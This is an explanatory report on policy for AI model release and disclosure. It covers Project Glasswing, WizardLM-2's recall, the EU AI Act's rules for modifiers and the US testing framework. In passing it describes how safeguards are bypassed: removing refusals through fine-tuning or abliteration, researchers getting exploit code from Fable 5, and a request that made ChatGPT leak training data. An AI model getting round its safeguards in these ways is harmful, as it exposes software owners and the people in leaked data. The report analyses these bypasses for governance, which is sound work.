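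*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, recommended staged release and partnerships to other developers. The case is reasonable as far as learning is concerned, since OpenAI knew more about GPT-2 in November than in February. It is harder to show that the delay made anyone safer, because the lack of misuse could mean either that the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals. Little outside the model changed in those months, and readers of fake news had no equivalent of a software update to install. OpenAI did publish a detector that recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

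### Claude Mythos Preview and its head start for defenders

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a much closer match to vulnerability disclosure. The model could find and exploit software flaws on a scale that alarmed Anthropic. The company kept it from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. On 7 April, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under its Project Glasswing programme. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more.

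Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's weights throughout. The partners used the model to search their own programs, and Anthropic used it to search open-source software and report what it found. The clearest success was with the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws with the model's help, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Mozilla could find a flaw, repair it and release the fix itself. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found about 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

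Open-source projects moved more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The company keeps a public count of the flaws it has disclosed to maintainers, at every severity level. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) preserved the May figures, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

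| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Disclosed, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number left open tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. At that rate of fixes, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The situation is probably somewhat better than these figures imply, because maintainers may fix flaws without telling Anthropic, and they had had little time to fix many of the most recently reported ones.

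VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company reports that Anthropic's records mark only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, and almost eight times as many as duplicates. It also complains that one of Anthropic's scanning tools leaves maintainers to check whether its findings are real. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. But the 37,966 include many findings that are not among the 5,087 Anthropic counts as disclosed, so dividing 217 by the larger number makes the response look worse than it was. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen compares the two sets of figures and finds some of the criticism sound and some based on a misreading, and also points out that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco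 repaired in their own products.

That hidden part may be the larger one. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic got the figure by surveying a limited number of partners, and it counts flaws found rather than fixed.

There is good evidence that people repaired software during the delay, and at Mozilla they repaired a lot of it. It is harder to establish whether this prevented attacks, because an analyst would need to know which of the repaired flaws attackers would have found if Anthropic had released the model in April. The programme also created a risk, because attackers can learn from every published fix where to look on machines that have not installed it. Anthropic acknowledged this in May, calling the time when people find flaws rapidly and patch them slowly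 a source of "new risks" (quoted in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*).

Anthropic could keep extending the restricted period, or give different groups access on different terms. In October it replaced the programme with three levels of access, each with its own checks on who may join. A developer that publishes weights can extend or vary access restrictions only until the day of publication.

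Anthropic could not control what other companies released. Within months, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, that model produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview. Defenders' exclusive access to such a tool was probably ending by then, whatever Anthropic decided about its own model.

### WizardLM-2, a recall that came too late

WizardLM-2 is an example of a developer trying to delay a release after publication. On 15 April 2024, a team at Microsoft published this family of open-weight models, which it had built by further training models from Mistral and Meta. The team took them down within about a day. It explained that it had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a check for offensive or harmful output that Microsoft required before release, and that it would publish the models again after completing the test.

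By then people had downloaded the weights and were posting their own copies on Hugging Face. The largest and smallest versions had been released under the Apache 2.0 license, so people were allowed to repost them. 404 Media reported that the models were soon widely available again. Commercial services continued to offer the largest one. The promised re-release did not happen that year.

No known harm came of this, and a missed toxicity test is a fairly minor omission. The models were probably about as safe as others of the time. But although Microsoft noticed within a day that its staff had broken its review rule, and acted at once, its response did not affect the copies people already had. The recall would have worked no better if the missing test had concerned biological weapons.

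The WizardLM-2 case also differs from the PHP case, in which people who learned of the flaws early weakened the protection by passing on information. The people who passed on copies of WizardLM-2 saw themselves as preserving something useful, and withdrawing the model drew attention to it.

### Point by point

The cases differ most in where the weakness is and who is in a position to repair it.

| | A software flaw, as in PHP | A closed model given first to defenders, as with Mythos Preview | A model whose weights are public |
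|---|---|---|---|
| What is flawed | The program | Other people's software, which the model can attack | The model's safeguards, and whatever the model can help attack |
| Who can fix it | The program's maintainers | The maintainers of the other software | The developer can correct the model; outsiders must fix the rest |
| Whether the fix reaches existing copies | When each owner or host installs it | The developer can change the model for everyone; software fixes spread at the usual pace | Only if each holder chooses to replace the file |
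| What ends the delay | An agreed date, a deadline or a leak | The developer's decision, or a rival model | Publication, which nobody can reverse |
| Who coordinates | The maintainers and the person who reported the flaw, sometimes with an outside coordinator | The developer | The developer before release, and usually nobody afterwards |

An owner who ignores the PHP fix mainly endangers their own server, so nearly every owner would want the fix if installing it took no effort. Owners delay because they forget, have old equipment or fear breaking something that works. Managed hosts removed most of the delay by installing the fix themselves. With a misused model, the person who holds the copy is the one harming others, so making the update convenient doesn't help.

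The two practices also treat different things as flaws. Repairing a PHP server leaves it working just as well, but removing a model's ability to find software flaws would take away something that many people, including defenders, want. In a staged release, the developer is therefore usually waiting for repairs to browsers, servers and other systems that belong to other people.

Software disclosure also has a clearer endpoint. The maintainers know when they have a fix, and Project Zero's deadline limits how long everyone else has to wait for it. A developer has no comparable sign that the world is ready for a model's weights, and commercial pressure may lead it to conclude that defenders are ready once it has a product to sell.

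### What has to change during the delay

A delay postpones harm even if nobody uses the time. But once the weights are out, attackers have the same tool against the same targets, and the developer has moved the danger to a later date without reducing it. To reduce it, someone has to close the weaknesses that the model would help attackers use. For software, the share of those weaknesses closed by the release date is roughly

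share closed = found × reported × fixed × installed,

where each term is the fraction of cases that get through that step, out of those that reached it. One weak step limits the total, however good the others are.

As a crude illustration from public figures, suppose defenders found and reported every flaw that mattered. Anthropic knew of fixes for 12% of the open-source flaws it had disclosed by November. Of the sites IPinfo was tracking on supported versions of PHP, 49% had installed the PHP fix after two weeks. If both rates applied to the same software, defenders would have closed about 6% of the weaknesses during the delay. This isn't an estimate of what Project Glasswing achieved, because the two rates cover different software and measure different things. But it shows how a programme could find thousands of flaws and leave most targets about as exposed as before. For software like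 Firefox, whose maker controls nearly every step, the share closed could be near 100%.

The delay is also useful only while attackers lack something equivalent. If a developer waits D days, and a comparable model becomes available to attackers after S days, then

useful head start = the smaller of D and S.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 stopped being useful on 22 August 2019, when others replicated the model. Closed models are now a few months ahead of open ones in hacking ability, and open-weight developers have shorter leads over each other. If a company's model is only as capable as existing open models, withholding it does not help defenders.

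Recent open releases have used far less than the time available. Moonshot allowed at most 11 days between opening Kimi K3 to users and its deadline for publishing the weights, and it took 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express reported that the serious flaws Mythos Preview found took about two weeks to patch on average, not counting the time needed to install the patches. An 11-day gap gives testers time to measure a model and warn people, but it is too short for most of the repairs.

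Delaying a release to allow time for repairs is less useful outside computer security. For biological weapons, the repairs would include better screening of DNA orders, stocks of vaccines and faster detection of outbreaks. These take years and depend mostly on governments, so a few weeks' delay would change almost nothing. Few people know how to turn a model's answers into a list of specific things to fix. For sexual images made without consent, there may be nothing the victim can repair. The comparison with vulnerability disclosure works best where the danger consists of separate, fixable errors in other people's products.

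### Reporting flaws in AI models

People also find flaws in the models themselves, such as ways around refusals, leaks of private training data, and harmful advice to vulnerable users. For closed models, researchers have used more or less the same disclosure procedure as for software. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a simple request that made ChatGPT repeat passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI could then block the request for every user at once on its own servers.

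Companies also began paying for such reports. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) describes a programme that offered up to $15,000 for a method that bypassed the company's safeguards across many dangerous subjects, and let participants attack a new safety system before its public release. The company running each programme decides what it covers.

The fullest proposal for something more general is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and a large group of researchers in security, law and machine learning. They write that researchers who find a flaw may not know whom to tell, may lose their accounts for testing without permission, and sometimes just post the result on social media. They propose three changes. Researchers would use a standard form to report which system has the flaw, how to reproduce it and whom it might hurt.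 Companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not just narrowly defined security flaws, and promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone whose model might have the same flaw, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

With open weights, protection from the developer matters less, because a researcher can download the model and test it in private with no account to lose, although licence terms may still cause trouble. Passing on reports matters far more, because a flaw in a popular open model may affect the developer, several hosts, dozens of companies that serve the model to customers and thousands of derivative models. The developer often doesn't know who most of those affected are. Tracing which models came from which others would have to come first, and Casper and colleagues list this as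 an unsolved problem.

Project Zero's and Anthropic's new 2026 disclosure deadlines apply to flaws in ordinary software, which AI now helps people find, and not to jailbreaks of downloadable models. It isn't clear what a 30-day deadline would mean for such a jailbreak, because there may be no fix to wait for.

An embargo on the PHP flaws protected every site while the maintainers prepared an update. An embargo on a method for bypassing Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals would give Moonshot and other companies that serve the model time to add filters that protect their customers' systems. It would do nothing about private copies, whose holders can keep using the method if they find it. A short embargo that lasts until the main services can act therefore seems sensible, but a longer one would mostly keep defenders from learning what the model will do.

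### When the weights are already public

A developer that learns of a serious flaw in published weights still has several options, and how useful they are depends on who wants the flaw fixed.

If the flaw harms the people who use the model, most of them will want the correction. Suppose a model writes insecure code in certain circumstances, or gives wrong doses in medical notes. The developer can publish corrected weights, put a warning on the old version's page and tell the companies it knows are using it. This is close to ordinary software disclosure, and has the same weakness at the last step, when users have to install the correction. The PHP figures suggest starting with the few companies that run a model for many customers. These companies can replace the file for all their customers, as managed hosts did with PHP, and this could reach most users well before individual owners act.

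Corrections spread more slowly to derivatives. Someone who fine-tuned the flawed version can't switch to the corrected one without losing their own training. They have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result. This is Willis's upstream patch gap, but closing it takes more work than it does in software. Many hobbyists who posted a derivative two years ago will not do that work.

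If the flaw makes misuse easier, a corrected version or a takedown request to hosts won't remove the copies attackers already have. The developer's most useful step may be to warn the people attackers could target with the model. For example, a developer that discovers after release that its model is good at attacking a certain kind of server can tell the maintainers of that server software and give them the test results and any fixes the model can generate. This would be like starting Project Glasswing after attackers already had the model. Defenders would have no head start, but they might still fix vulnerabilities before many of them are exploited.

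A flaw found in one release also gives the developer a reason to delay a successor that shares it, or to keep that successor behind an API until the flaw is fixed. This is the only one of these measures that the developer fully controls, and it applies only to weights it has not yet published.

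## Who answers for a modified model under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act leaves most duties for a published model with its original developer, even after other people alter it. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on AI models, expects a person who modifies a model to take on duties only after a very large amount of further training.

### Duties before and after release

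The Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name, whether free or paid. Uploading weights to a public site counts as offering the model, and the developer, not the host, is the provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

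The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of all providers. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as biological incidents, cyberattacks or loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the current law, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It can also add other models by decision.

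| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
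| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* lists that deadline as still in force after the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so the later deadline does not apply to it.

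A developer must estimate a model's training computation before the main training run starts, and tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10²⁵ operations. The developer may argue that the model should be left out of the class because it is less capable than the most advanced models, but the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason. The developer must then test the model and reduce its risks, but does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

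The developer must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout the model's life, including after release. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the main training run as work on a single model. If Kimi K3 is a systemic-risk model, Moonshot had to carry its risk assessment forward when it trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro. The Commission applies a different test to an outsider who trains the published weights further.

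### Why the open-source relief stops at systemic risk

The Commission gives two reasons for lifting some duties from open-source developers. Open models help research and the economy, and published weights, with information on the model's design and use, already provide much of the transparency that the waived documents are meant to provide. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the training-data summary and copyright policy remain compulsory.

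Neither reason helps with systemic risk, since publishing a model neither measures nor reduces its dangers. Recital 112, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's rules, adds that early notification is especially important for open-source models because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

The relief also depends on the licence, which must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include limiting use to research and requiring extra permission for products with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission, so Llama models apparently do not qualify. Apache 2.0 has no such requirement. A developer can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety and still qualify, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

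### The one-third threshold

The Act does not define when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the result. The Commission's answer is that the change must make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, it uses

operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original.

A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it instead uses a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model, or one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

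A modifier who passes the threshold must provide technical documents only for the modification, and a copyright policy and data summary only for the data used in it. If the original model is a systemic-risk model, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission presumes that the new model is still among the most capable.

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, so a fine-tune that uses 10²¹ operations falls more than 10,000 times below it. To convert these figures into money, the Commission's formula for operations can be written as

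processor-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

In its example with Nvidia's H100 processor, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an average of 50% of that peak. At that speed and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the fine-tune would take about 560 hours and cost around $1,100, while reaching the threshold would cost about $15 million.

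OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. On the same assumptions, that is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

| Original model | Threshold for a modifier (operations) | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 million | $15 million |
| Systemic-risk model, figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 million | $3.7 million |
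| gpt-oss-120b, estimated | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 700,000 | $1.4 million |
| Other general-purpose model, figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 19,000 | $37,000 |

A seven-figure budget, like the one OpenAI gave its imagined attacker, could therefore be above or below the threshold for gpt-oss. Spending $1 million on processor time would not reach it, but $5 million would buy more time than the original training took. At $3 an hour, reaching it would cost $2.1 million. Reinforcement learning might need a larger budget, because much of the cost goes on generating attempts, and for models outside the systemic-risk class the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights.

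A modifier who crossed the line would not face much scrutiny either. As the new provider, it would presumably owe a copyright policy, a data summary and perhaps some documents, but no safety tests, unless the combined training passed 10²⁵ operations. Reaching that total would cost about $7 million in further training.

### Why the Commission measures computing power

Developers can fairly easily estimate the computation used in training, which usually rises with the size of the model and the amount of training data. The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original computation to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data, which regulators and users would want documented. It also thinks the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk.

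The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be easier to reach when modifying a large model than a small one. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, and says it may change the test as technology and the market develop.

Removing safeguards takes very little computation. Training many language models takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations, so fine-tuning reaches the threshold only when it uses about a third as many tokens as the original training. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, about 1/600 of the number needed to reach the threshold. Abliteration can undo most of a model's refusals without any training, so it doesn't register on this measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos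 and Reddel, 2025) argues that existing governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks from models whose safeguards people can bypass after release.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation. A hobbyist who removed a model's refusals in ten minutes would therefore have little reason to expect to hear from the Commission. The Commission could still argue that computing power is only an indicator, and that its underlying criterion includes a significant change in systemic risk. On that reading, an edit that used little computation might make its author a provider.

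A better argument for leaving small modifications out is that most people who post modified models on Hugging Face could not run a serious safety test, but the original developer can. The developer also knows that someone will remove the refusals. The Commission's reasoning about large changes implies that small ones are foreseeable, so the original developer's risk assessment should cover them. This division of work is sensible for systemic-risk models. For models below that class, the Act's model rules don't require anyone to test what happens when the refusals are gone. These models probably include gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested this way under its own policy.

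The threshold also does little about the chains of modification that worried METR. Three companies could each add training equal to 20% of the original model's to the previous company's version, for a total of 60%, without any of them passing the one-third threshold.

### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code, which is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter deals with modification more directly than the compute threshold does. Signatories agree to use safeguards robust enough against pressure such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, taking into account how they release the model. They also agree to test models with at least the skill of realistic misusers. For open weights, this should mean testing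 versions with the refusals removed, much as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did, although the code leaves the choice of attacker largely to the developer.

The code does not forbid publishing weights. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse, and withholding the weights at first. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the last as starting with API access for registered users and widening access after successful monitoring. Once the weights are public, a developer can monitor code repositories, forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

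*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Developers that do not sign have the same legal duties but must explain separately how they meet them, and they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

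The drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure. The Commission had not done so by late November. Raising the figure would spare smaller developers, but any open-source model that fell out of the class would regain its exemptions and no longer need safety tests.

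### Providers outside the EU

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the same rule in the amended text. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before release unless its model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

A developer can avoid being treated as the model's provider by clearly ruling out the model's distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. The Llama 4 licence probably does not meet this condition, because it still lets people in the EU use products built with the model.

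The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, outside testing and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those contacted and notes that a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

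If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Withdrawing an open-weight model would do little about copies already downloaded, as with Microsoft's recall of WizardLM-2, but a fine can still influence the developer's next release.

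### Rules for products and crimes

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products and services that people build with models. These rules depend on what the product does, so they apply regardless of how much training went into it. A company that builds a hiring tool on a lightly modified model will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed these requirements partly because technical standards were late. Chatbots already have to identify themselves as AI, and companies that publish deepfakes have to label them.

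Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. This is probably the Act's most useful rule against harmful derivatives, because it can apply to a company that runs an "undressing" service on altered open weights, however cheap the alteration was. Fines for breaking the Act's prohibitions can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act does much less about someone who alters a model at home for private use, since its rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity.

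That person is still subject to criminal law. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who break into computer systems and people who supply programs designed mainly for such attacks, intending them to be used that way. A prosecutor could try to apply the offence of supplying such programs to someone who fine-tunes a model for ransomware and advertises it for that purpose, but a court would have to decide whether a model with many other uses fits the definition. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing fake sexual images of people without their consent, where serious harm is likely. These laws apply whatever the person spent on the model, but the police have to identify the offender first, usually after the harm has happened.

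## The US testing programme that exempts open weights

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Its main scheme for testing AI models before release is voluntary, covers only hacking ability and, according to press reports, leaves out open-weight models. But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models within days of release. It could not have done this if people had already downloaded the weights.

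### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who will also get the model early.

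News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or distributing models.

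The order does not mention open weights or call for testing altered versions of a model. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers examine only the supplied model M or also the altered versions in R(M, b). Biology is outside its scope.

Two other parts of the order may do more about altered models than the testing scheme does. One creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The other directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Both apply whether an attacker rents a closed model or alters a downloaded one.

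### Reports of the August framework

White House staff presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it and would give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know about the exemption only from anonymous sources, and their accounts differ on whose models are exempt.

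*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the framework does not apply to open-source or open-weight models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that officials told American companies their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open models made by American companies. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), which relays American reports, says the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking ability.

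All four accounts are consistent if the framework covers only closed American models, but nobody can confirm this without the text. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version appears to have followed. Xinhua also reports that open-weight models exempt at first might face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

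When officials settled the exemption, it probably excluded few models that the benchmark would have caught, because open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking. But the gap was already shrinking, and GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had hastened the government's effort. A threshold based on ability would cover such a model automatically, but the exemption covers all open models until someone decides to end it. It also gives the least scrutiny to open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

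Government testers can still examine open models outside the framework. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had already assessed GLM-5.2 by itself and Kimi K3 with its British counterpart.

A later agreement is broader but also voluntary. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised to monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to have an outside auditor and a board committee check the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the year. Several signatories, including Meta and OpenAI, publish weights but cannot monitor the copies that people run privately.

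### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners.

Three days later the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was cutting off every user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not exclude only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

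The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, which is from a series whose weights Moonshot publishes. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone with those weights could have produced the demonstration throughout the suspension. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it disclosed which models it had compared, so others could repeat the tests.

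To get the models back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These included giving government testers early access to future models and their safeguards. The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear what had changed to address the department's concern about foreign users.

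The government and Anthropic could do several things in those 18 days that nobody can do with downloaded weights.

| Step taken with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The same step with downloaded weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic cut off every user | Each holder can keep running their own copy |
| Anthropic added a filter for all Fable 5 users | Each holder decides whether to use the filter |
| The government let selected US organisations have Mythos 5 back first | Nobody can choose who keeps access |

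Export controls might stop an American company from publishing a model's weights, but the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

The suspension also made the testing scheme seem less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice, without a law or public rules. The think tank criticises the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point about pressure. If the exemption is as reported, a developer of open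 weights avoids most of that pressure before publication, when it could still affect the release.

### The dispute over open models

The last two US administrations have been reluctant to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed models with widely available weights for President Biden. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare the risks with those of closed models and other technology, and prepare to act if the risks grew. A blanket exemption from the main testing scheme is hard to reconcile with that advice, which depends on the government continuing to test open models.

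Some Trump administration officials are more vocal in their support for open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said American open-source AI has a "tremendous role" to play and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. David Sacks, an administration adviser, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain safety rules that keep smaller competitors out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line on Chinese models in July, saying they should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that American models had no detailed standards either. Bessent has also proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the one for securities brokers, that would give AI companies a significant say in safety reviews.

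Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories of the July open letter against restricting open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend and Anthropic did not. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

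The signatories want rigorous evaluation, with protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is workable for a closed model, because a government that sees harm can order the company to change or withdraw the model. With open weights, the harm may become clear only after publication. But restricting a model in advance means giving up its benefits based on a forecast, and most open models never contribute to a serious attack.

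In a June essay, Dario Amodei argued that Trump's order should go further and that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under his plan, as The Decoder describes it, qualified outsiders would test models for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. An agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft.

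In July, Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the open letter, in which he called for mandatory tests of both open and closed models but exempted less capable ones. He also argued that barring American companies from using Chinese open models would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for research.

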